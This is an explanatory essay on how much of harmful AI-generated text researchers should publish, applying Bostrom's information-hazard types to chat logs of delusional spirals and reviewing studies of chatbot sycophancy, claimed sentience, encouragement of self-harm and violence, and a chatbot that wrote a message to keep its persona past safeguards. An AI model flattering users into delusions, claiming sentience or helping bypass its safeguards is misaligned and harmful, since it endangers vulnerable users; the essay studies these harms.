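# AI-generated text that can harm its readers, and how much of it researchers should publish

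## What an information hazard is and how it applies to AI-generated text

A researcher who studies the harms of AI chatbots may have a transcript of a conversation in which a chatbot deepened its user's delusion. Before publishing the study, the researcher has to decide how much of the transcript to include. Readers need some of it because a claim about what a chatbot wrote is hard to judge without seeing the text. But printing that evidence exposes new people to the same text that seems to have affected the user.

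Several research groups already have to decide how much of this text to publish. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One participant talked with a chatbot about drugs, misdiagnosed mental illness and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. Another came to believe that the AI was sentient and died by suicide while still exchanging messages with it.

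An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading information. The term comes from philosophy and predates modern chatbots, and it needs some adjustment to fit their output.

### Language models, sycophancy and delusions

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. In part of the further training, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, accurate or not. This is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter and elevate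 its user.

The DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis is the wider term. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the clinical literature, describes it as a syndrome in which a clinically significant distortion of reality shows itself mainly as delusions or hallucinations. (Clinical hallucinations are perceptions without an outside stimulus. The "hallucinations" of a language model are simply false outputs.)

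The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", but no diagnostic manual recognises such a condition. The known cases consist mostly of delusions, with few reports of hallucinations and little of the disordered thinking that clinicians associate with psychosis, so the word fits them badly. Au Yeung and colleagues add that the label implies a cause nobody has yet established, that it stigmatises, and that people already stretch it to cover mania and emotional dependence. The psychiatrist John Torous, whose work Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes, also regards it as a media label for several distinct phenomena. The label may still be useful, because its familiarity could prompt a doctor to ask a new patient about chatbots.

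"AI delusions" means delusional beliefs that a chatbot helped to form or strengthen. It is the more careful term for describing a transcript because it names a symptom, which can show in what a person writes, whereas a diagnosis requires a clinician and a patient. Moore and colleagues chose it for a similar reason. The definition still implies that the chatbot contributed to the beliefs, so Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated", which indicates a link without claiming a cause.

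### Bostrom's definition and the types that matter here

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" and defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm itself or help somebody to do harm. He sorted these hazards by how the information travels and by what kind of damage it does. He meant these categories as a vocabulary and did not say how common or serious each type is.

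Data hazards come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in a transcript is a persona prompt, a short text that makes a chatbot adopt a particular character. Anyone with the exact wording can paste it into a new conversation, while someone who knows only that such prompts exist would have to write and test their own.

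An attention hazard can arise from material that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless options, and pointing to the potent ones shortens the search. A paper that picks out, from thousands of messages, the five that moved the user most has done that search for everybody. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Conspicuous black bars in a published transcript might draw a little attention in the same way.

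Template hazards involve imitating an example without being told a rule, as when a company copies a rival's structure or a person adopts the manners of the people around them. A long chatbot transcript offers such a template. It shows how the user framed questions, what they did when the chatbot resisted and which replies they encouraged, and a reader could learn the pattern even though no sentence states it.

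Other types of information hazard harm the person who receives the information. Bostrom's example of a psychological reaction hazard is a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Similarly, a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user may distress a reader even if they believe none of it.

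A neuropsychological hazard depends on how human brains in particular work, and would not harm a more idealised mind. The clearest example is photosensitive epilepsy. In 1997 a Japanese cartoon with a strobe effect sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. Printed text has no strobe, so the comparison is loose, but Bostrom's more general remark that new information interacts with what is already in the mind, sometimes for the worse, does apply to text.

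In an ideological hazard, information harms a person by combining with their false or incomplete beliefs. Bostrom's example is Bob, who believes that a certain scripture is literally true and intends to do whatever it commands. Unknown to Bob, the scripture commands people to drink sea water. Telling him this could harm him, but it wouldn't harm a neighbour who doesn't share his belief. A chatbot transcript could similarly harm a reader who already suspects that chatbots are hidden minds with messages for chosen people.

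Another type, the evocation hazard, is relevant to the choice between quoting and paraphrasing. A vivid description can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event does not. The sentence "The chatbot told the user that he had a sacred mission" conveys what happened, while quoting the chatbot's own paragraph about the mission also reproduces the rhythm and warmth that may have made it persuasive.

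### The trouble with "true"

Bostrom restricted his definition to true information because he thought many of the ways falsehoods do harm were obvious. For example, someone who wrongly believes a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. But delusional output is mostly false (e.g. the chatbot tells a user they have overturned physics) or fictional (e.g. it plays a character who has "awakened"), so the definition, read strictly, excludes nearly all of it.

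In a footnote, Bostrom also excludes the harm that utterances do as acts, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. Much of what happens in a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together, is of this kind. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists allegations that chatbots advised users to stop their medication and see less of family and friends. Such advice does harm by urging users to act, largely regardless of whether it is true.

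Early work on language models kept Bostrom's restriction to true information. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applied his definition to models that leak or correctly infer private facts, such as a home address. The six-part list that *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from in classifying AI risks puts false output under a separate heading, misinformation harms. A transcript of a delusional spiral doesn't fit clearly under either information hazards or misinformation harms, since its sentences may be false while the transcript is an accurate record of the conversation.

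An accurate report of a false text can still be an information hazard, as Bob's case shows. Bostrom points out that a true piece of information harms Bob: the scripture calls for drinking sea water. This is true even if the command itself is wrong. Likewise, a journal article that prints a chatbot's reply reports only that a model produced those words on a certain occasion. That report is true, and it could still hurt a reader who believes whatever chatbots say.

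Studies of transcripts usually also convey that the text had a certain effect on its user, which is far harder to establish than what the model wrote. A log cannot show that the user would have stayed well without the text. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of harm and cautioned that retrospective, unverified accounts like these provide no evidence of causality. Claiming an effect also adds to the hazard, because it marks the passage as potent, whether or not it is.

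Bostrom's framework is about true information, but most of it also applies to accurate records of false text. A persona prompt works when someone pastes it, a selection of passages directs attention, and a vivid paragraph stirs its reader's emotions, whether or not the sentences are true. False text can also distress readers.

The trade-off does change with AI-generated text. Bostrom's cases involve withholding a truth from someone, and he allows that the dying mother might be better off knowing it. A reader who never sees a chatbot's revelations about the cosmos loses evidence about the chatbot, but no truth about the cosmos. A count or a paraphrase can supply only part of that evidence, because nobody can check a researcher's interpretation of a reply they cannot see.

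For AI-generated text, the workable definition is therefore the broader one, a risk that arises from spreading information, true or false. Almost anything could qualify under this definition, but Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* suggests a useful limit. Harm need not have occurred, but there should be a specific reason to expect it. Without such a reason, the post recommends the term "potential information hazard", and it warns against calling whole fields, such as biology, information hazards. Applying this to a transcript means naming who might be harmed and how.

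### Three routes to harm

A delusional conversation can cause harm when someone takes part in it, reads the record of it, or learns a technique from that record.

A chatbot composes its replies for the person using it. Augustin and colleagues argue that user and chatbot construct the belief together from the user's own ideas and history, and they mention a man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in such a conversation. A transcript does not adapt to its reader's life, respond to their doubts or continue the next evening. Evidence that a conversation harmed its user is therefore weak evidence that the transcript would harm anyone else. Showing reader harm, meaning harm to someone who reads a text without having taken part in the conversation, requires separate evidence.

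Misuse harm occurs when someone learns from a published text how to affect others and uses that technique to harm them. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot supplied one, and the participant pasted it into several conversations, revising it as they went. Printing the full message would show every reader the technique, and some might try it on themselves.

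Writers on information hazards have long distinguished harm to the person who knows something from harm that person can do to others, though they disagree about names. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, by Liu and Writer, summarises a 2020 lecture in which Anders Sandberg described three classes. Direct hazards hurt the knower by their nature. State-of-mind hazards spoil a mental state that the knower values, as a spoiler for a novel does. External hazards allow somebody to cause harm more widely, through malice or incompetence. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed keeping "infohazard" for things a person would rather not hear, and settled on "exfohazard" for the rest. A commenter objected that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and saw no reason why they should stop.

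The choice of word matters because some rules for handling dangerous information cover only misuse, not direct harm to the reader. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on information hazards that forbids detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee document every decision to withhold research material, on a form whose first question is who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale. A committee that starts from that question could easily overlook harm to a reader who misuses nothing.

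### Who may be exposed

Publishing a conversation can make the original user relive it. They may read their own words and the replies that once convinced them, perhaps while still recovering, and other people may recognise the user. Morrin and colleagues withhold the free-text accounts behind their study to protect privacy.

Annotators, who read transcripts to label them, have by far the most exposure of anyone on the research side. Five members of Moore's team read three logs in full and samples from every log, and the team labelled 560 messages by hand to check the language model that labelled the rest. Annotators know what they are reading and have colleagues to talk to. Peer reviewers may see more of the material than the journal prints, and they often work alone.

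Readers of the finished paper see the least AI-generated text, but they are the largest group, and the researchers can't know who they all are. Many will be clinicians or other researchers. People who have had similar conversations with an AI, and their families, also have good reason to look the paper up. An excerpt that a specialist easily recognizes as sycophancy may seem to one of them to confirm their beliefs.

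Language models belong on the list too, because developers train them on text from the web, including research papers. This risk fits Bostrom's category of information system hazard, in which an input adversely affects the behaviour of a non-human system. His examples in 2011 were computer viruses and software failures. A transcript on a public web page is a newer kind of input. Unless the developer filters it out, a future model may learn from it how a chatbot talks to a person who is losing touch with reality.

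## Judging what the conversation did to its user

A transcript of a delusional spiral usually contains a few extravagant replies, which may not explain the harm even if they seem to. If the words of those replies caused it, the same words might affect somebody else. The harm could also have come from the whole exchange, with hundreds of replies fitted to one person over weeks and no single reply decisive. Or the person could already have been falling ill, and would have become ill without a chatbot.

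Each explanation predicts something different. If particular words caused the harm, the user's beliefs should shift after those words and stay shifted. If the exchange caused it, the effect should depend on repetition and on how closely the chatbot follows the user. If an illness was already developing, symptoms should appear before the heavy chatbot use. Randomly assigning people to chatbots that encourage or question their delusions would be unethical, so the evidence comes from chat logs, simulations and medical records.

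### How the loop works

The loop begins when a user offers an idea, often tentatively. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues was discussing physics with a chatbot. The chatbot gave a wrong explanation, and the participant began to think they had invented a way to see into the future.

In the logs, the chatbot commonly rephrased and extended what the user had said, and told them that they were unique and that their idea had grand implications. The user can easily mistake this bigger, more fluent version of their own idea for a second opinion.

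The user then returns with more conviction and states what they had earlier asked. A chatbot that tends to agree is likely to agree with this stronger claim as well. The participant with the physics theory decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for that decision too.

Finally, the chatbot explains away counterevidence. Another participant showed it articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted their belief that AI was awakening. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress, so they could then take a friend's objection as further proof.

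Psychiatrists have long known a human version of this, *folie à deux*, in which one person's false belief grows through contact with another. The chatbot version is plausible and fits individual transcripts well, but researchers would need larger samples to tell whether it is typical.

### What the logs of 19 users contain

Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. The 391,562 messages came from 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person supplied nearly a third of all the messages. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

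After reading the logs, the team drew up a list of codes, which are labels such as "the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient", each with a written definition, examples and exclusions. They cut the initial 53 codes to 28, covering sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To count a match, the team required a score of seven for most codes and nine for codes about harm and a few others.

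To check the results, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, ten that the language model had flagged and ten at random, and three people labelled each one. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the language model and the human majority. The model matched the majority on 77.9% of the messages.

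Those are respectable figures for such a subjective task, but the errors are mostly false positives. The language model caught 183 of the 191 messages that the human majority marked, but it also flagged 116 that the majority rejected. Among the messages drawn at random, it flagged 49 and people flagged 25. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high for some codes, and the checks suggest which ones.

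| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages (average across users) | Flagged test messages that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Raised metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
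| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The evidence for the affirmation and the claims of sentience looks solid. The enlarging step of the loop is much less certain, because human raters barely agreed on the grand-significance code that should capture it (kappa 0.167). The data are weakest on how often the chatbot dismissed counterevidence, which is vivid in a few transcripts but has no good count. The language model found it in 2.7% of messages, but on the test messages the human raters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

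The paper's introduction puts sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the chart it cites gives more than 70% in its caption. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the text counts claims of a unique connection with the user as sycophancy, while the frequency table lists them under relationships. Moving that code could change the total by at most 7.7 percentage points. The team's later summary keeps "more than 70%", which is the safer figure to cite.

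In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. All 19 users wrote as if it were sentient and expressed affection for it, and 15 sent at least five messages that the language model coded as romantic. After a romantic message from the user, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The usual rate is the rate across all users' logs, so part of the increase only reflects that some users had romantic conversations and others did not.

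Romantic messages were also associated with longer conversations. For each code, the researchers compared messages with and without it at the same relative position in a conversation, and counted how many messages followed. On average, more than twice as many followed a romantic message from either side, and over 50% more followed a claim of sentience. Such messages may keep people talking, but it's just as possible that people already attached to a chatbot both talk longer and hear more declarations of love. The researchers leave both explanations open.

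Because suicidal and violent thoughts are so serious, two researchers checked every message in which the language model had detected them. They confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. Within the three messages after a suicidal one, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

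The chatbot responded worse to violent messages, though the paper's figures are again inconsistent. One passage reports that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, but the accompanying chart gives 33.3%. The 17% is almost certainly a slip, because the same chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. The introduction and the later summary both put encouragement at a third.

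Even the corrected figure is fragile. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones, so these percentages describe a handful of people. The people checked the users' messages by hand but not all of the chatbot's replies, and of ten test messages that the language model had flagged as facilitating violence, the human majority confirmed three. (Those ten came from all the logs. The flags may be more accurate right after an explicit threat.)

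The sample limits conclusions about causes. The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the team left out logs without evidence of delusions. There is no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so the study cannot show that sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones. The data include no official diagnoses or medical outcomes, and all the relationships between codes are correlations. The study does establish that the chatbots often behaved as the loop requires, but not whether that behaviour affected the users' beliefs.

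### Why repeated agreement can mislead a careful user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program that always agrees can convince a simulated user who makes no errors of reasoning. The user is a Bayesian reasoner, who holds each belief with some probability and revises it according to how much better new evidence fits one hypothesis than the other. The user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, the true answer is yes.

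Each round of conversation has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. Second, the chatbot privately looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Third, it replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. Fourth, she updates her belief, assuming the reply was impartial.

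The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when even 10% of replies were sycophantic. At 100%, it happened in half the conversations, because the user became certain of whichever opinion she had voiced first. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models in 2025 were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

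One control condition helps show whether the harm comes from the words or from the exchange. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Both it and the sycophantic chatbot made things up, and both had the same four possible claims available, but the random one caused fewer spirals at every setting above zero. Only the sycophantic chatbot's replies depended on what the user had just said, so in this model, at least, the exchange does some harm that the sentences alone don't explain.

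Making the chatbot truthful helped somewhat, but the rate of spirals still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which true facts to mention. Warning the user helped more. An informed user, who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how much, suffered far fewer spirals and could recognise a chatbot that flattered too often. But when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Combining both measures kept the rate low but did not eliminate the effect. The truthful sycophant harmed informed users more than the lying one did, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

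The word "ideal" in the title describes only how the user calculates, and the uninformed user calculates perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The simulation also uses somewhat arbitrary settings and leaves out friends, sleep, loneliness and every source of information other than the chatbot, so we can learn little from its rates about how many real users will spiral. It does undermine the inference that someone who spiralled must have reasoned badly.

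Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that she has discovered a new law of physics, or odds of 1 to 99. She asks a chatbot if her idea is correct, and it says yes. She believes it is twice as likely to say yes when an idea is correct as when it is wrong, so she doubles the odds to 2 to 99. She then asks again in different words, and it says yes again.

After six agreements the odds are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. After seven they are 128 to 99, or 56%, and she now thinks she is more likely right than wrong. Ten agreements bring her to 91% and fourteen to over 99%. A conversation of median length in Moore's logs, 14 messages, would contain about seven replies.

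Her mistake is to double the odds each time the chatbot agrees. If the chatbot agrees automatically, it would have agreed whether or not the idea was correct, so its agreement should leave her at 1%. Even if she is a little sceptical and raises the odds by only a tenth each time, she still passes 50% after 49 agreements, and some of the participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

Each of the seven replies had the same effect on her, and removing any one of them would leave her at 39%. A researcher searching her transcript for the reply that convinced her would still probably pick the seventh, because that is where she crosses 50%.

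### Who drives the spiral

Real users are harder to judge than simulated ones, and they may drive the whole process while the chatbot merely echoes them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using a language model to label whether each of 390,447 messages in 19 users' chat logs endorsed a delusion. The model labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as doing so.

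In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model includes four such effects: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on their own later messages. For each effect, the researchers estimated its initial strength, how many turns it takes to fall by half, and how much influence had built up, on average, over the real conversations. They measured strength in log-odds, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the odds of a delusional message are about 2.7 times as high.

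| Path of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse, which counts against the view that the chatbot only echoes the user. A delusional message from the user had the sharpest immediate effect, making a delusional reply far more likely, but only briefly. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest in total. For about a quarter of its messages, its own earlier output had raised the odds of a delusional reply more than sevenfold, while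 the equivalent figure for users was 2.8%.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's consistency with itself did more to keep delusions going than sycophancy, which public debate has mostly blamed. The chatbot may be consistent because a language model continues the text so far, including its own replies, so a chatbot that has called its user a prophet is likely to keep treating the user as one.

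In this model, the effect of a delusional reply on the user has a half-life of 0.81 turns, so half of it is gone before the user sends another message. Influence builds up only because new replies arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. This pattern suggests that the harm comes from the exchange rather than from a few potent sentences. However, the model averages over thousands of replies and could easily miss a single message that permanently changed someone's mind.

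The researchers tested whether chatbot messages help predict what the user writes later, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. This is evidence about timing, and a hidden common cause might produce the same pattern as a real influence. For example, a user who has not slept for two nights may write in a way that draws delusional replies, then become more delusional from lack of sleep. The labels also contain errors, and they record what a message says, which may differ from what its writer believes.

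Replaying the conversations to other chatbots removes some of the uncertainty about the chatbot's role. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave various models 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users and scored the replies. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded. Part of that drop arose because the team had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when given the same stretches again. Still, the large differences between models mean that the user's words did not determine the chatbot's answer.

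The same study varied how much earlier conversation the chatbot received. With 350 more messages of history, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The user's latest message was the same in both conditions, so a researcher who sees only the final exchange will misjudge why the chatbot replied as it did. However, no user read these new replies, and the experiment cannot show whether a better chatbot would have kept anyone well.

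### What clinicians have recorded

Clinical reports can record how someone was sleeping, which drugs they took and whether they had been ill before, which chat logs rarely show. The most detailed early report is *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). It describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She thought he had left behind a digital version of himself that a chatbot could help her unlock.

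López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the chatbot at one point told the user that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible. But she had urged it to answer in a spirit of magical realism, and it also told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging and reassured her that she was not crazy. Her prompts and the chatbot's replies both shaped the exchange. She also had other risk factors, including prescribed stimulants and an inclination to magical thinking, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tabulates published cases, records that she had gone 36 hours short of sleep before the psychosis began. The case shows that delusions can emerge during heavy chatbot use in someone with no previous psychosis, but not which of these factors was necessary.

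Other case reports are at least as tangled:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose mania came from substance use. The chatbot appeared to corroborate his delusions and contradicted medical advice.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at hospital with a fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so a physical illness may have played a part.
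- In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treating it before he started to spend most evenings alone with an AI. Here the illness clearly came first.

Striking cases are more likely to be written up as case reports. Medical records cover more people, but in less detail. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard of case notes from a large psychiatric service. The review found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. All of them already had a mental illness, so the review provides almost no evidence about how often healthy users become ill.

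In the largest search so far, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) looked for words related to AI in behavioural health care notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and, where chatbot use had worsened a psychosis, assigned the chatbot one of four roles. A *catalyst* brings on symptoms in someone previously healthy, and an *amplifier* worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. A *coauthor* develops a harmful story with the patient, and an *object* is what the delusion is about.

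Of 215,712 patients, 28 (0.013%) fell into this group. The chatbot was an amplifier for 18 of them and a catalyst for three. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggested that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they want an explanation of what is happening to them and a chatbot will always supply one.

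### Whether chatbots cause psychosis or worsen it

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who worked on the case of the bereaved woman, describes three possibilities in the article by López González. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom. One of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Chatbot use could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone already predisposed.

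The evidence so far suggests that chatbots worsen psychosis more often than they cause it. At Vanderbilt, cases in which the chatbot was an amplifier outnumbered those in which it was a catalyst by six to one. Most of the detailed case reports include sleeplessness, drugs or an earlier illness, any of which can lead to psychosis without a chatbot. If chatbots often made healthy people psychotic, hospitals should be seeing many more patients. John Torous, the psychiatrist whose scepticism the Harvard Gazette reported, expected a surge of such patients in his clinic but did not see one.

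Delusions have always drawn on the technology of their time, and radio and television supplied the content of many without necessarily causing them. Chatbots may also shape delusions without causing them, perhaps by making them more grandiose. In the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as frequent as paranoid or persecutory ones, which might reflect chatbots' sycophancy. After months of flattery, a person who was going to become delusional anyway might believe they are a prophet rather than a victim. But unlike radios, chatbots answer their users, and judging by the logs, this seems to make a difference.

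The clinical figures probably understate the problem, because a search of medical notes finds only cases in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. It misses everyone who never sought psychiatric care, which may include people who spent months on an imaginary discovery and then recovered. The cases all come from one site, Vanderbilt, and nobody has clinically validated the four categories. A rater who finds a trace of earlier symptoms will tend to choose "amplifier", although many people have such traces and never become ill. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The model may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing.

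Others think even the weaker claim goes too far. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review on patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Strictly speaking, that is right, since nobody has compared similar patients with and without a sycophantic chatbot. Worsening is still the better-supported hypothesis, because it fits the order of events in most cases, and both the simulations and the analysis of timing suggest how it could happen.

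The line between causing and worsening a delusion is less sharp than the dispute suggests. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. According to Mehta and colleagues, a clinical delusion differs mainly in how firmly a person holds it, how much it preoccupies them and how much distress it brings. A chatbot that turns a passing suspicion into a conviction that fills someone's day has both worsened an existing idea and produced an illness where there was none. The distinction matters little to the person affected, and calling the chatbot an "amplifier" should not imply that it wasn't responsible for the harm.

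The distinction mostly limits what a researcher with a transcript can claim. The researcher can use the transcript to show how many times a chatbot affirmed a belief and that the user's statements grew firmer. To claim that the chatbot made the user ill, the researcher also needs to know when the first symptoms appeared and what else was happening then. Sarma, Pierre and colleagues at Stanford planned to begin collecting such evidence in 2026 by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records.

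## Judging what the transcript could do to a reader

No published study appears to have measured what happens to people who only read a delusional transcript. The chat-log studies by Moore and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues covered only the people who had the conversations. A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give some healthy volunteers a transcript of a delusional spiral and others a harmless one of the same length, then compare the two groups' beliefs and moods over the following weeks.

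Until someone runs that experiment, any estimate of harm to readers must be inferred from other material. The nearest substitutes are false headlines, AI-written persuasive messages and reports of suicide. None closely resembles a transcript, but each shares a feature with it that might do harm.

### Suicide contagion

Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), in which a young man takes his own life, reportedly led to a spike in suicides among young men across Europe. Researchers call a rise in suicides after media coverage the Werther effect, or suicide contagion. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that had counted suicides in a population before and after news coverage, with at most two months of follow-up. Its main results come from the 20 studies with the lower risk of bias.

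In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the coverage reported the celebrity's method, suicides by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). For reporting on suicide in general, each additional article was associated with a rise of 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

These studies can't prove that the coverage caused the deaths, since they compare whole populations and do not record who read what. The 13% may also be too high. Small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the literature, and three of the 14 studies behind the figure concerned the same actor, Robin Williams. Keeping only the best of those three lowers the estimate to 10%. The result on methods is harder to attribute to other causes, because a recession might raise suicides in general but would not specifically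 increase those by the method in the news.

The researchers suggest several mechanisms: readers may identify with the person who died, the coverage may make suicide seem a normal response to trouble, and the details may give a vulnerable person a method. A method is the same information whether a newspaper or a chatbot supplies it, so the evidence about methods applies almost unchanged to transcripts.

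Identification is harder to predict. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers' deaths and by 8% in studies of other celebrities' deaths, which suggests that fame and public affection matter. The user in a published transcript is usually anonymous, so readers may identify with them less. But a reader who has spent months confiding in a chatbot may see more of themselves in that user than in an entertainer. A transcript could also normalise suicide more directly than a news report does if one of the chatbot's replies treats suicide as a sensible answer to the user's problems.

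A research paper is probably more like general reporting than like weeks of headlines about a famous death. But the near-zero figure for general reporting is only mildly reassuring, because it comes from five studies that had a median follow-up of one day and covered harmful, harmless and helpful articles together.

In an older analysis that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite, suicides rose by 2.6 per million people in the month after a celebrity's suicide. If a paper had 10,000 readers and affected each of them as strongly as coverage of a celebrity's suicide affects an average member of the public, the expected number of additional deaths would be 0.026, or about one for every 40 such papers. This estimate is crude. It may be too high, because the newer analysis found a smaller effect and one paper is far less intrusive than national coverage. It may also be too low, because people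 who look up a paper on chatbots and suicide are more likely than average to be at risk themselves. The risk to any one reader is tiny, but it still justifies leaving out a detail that the argument does not need.

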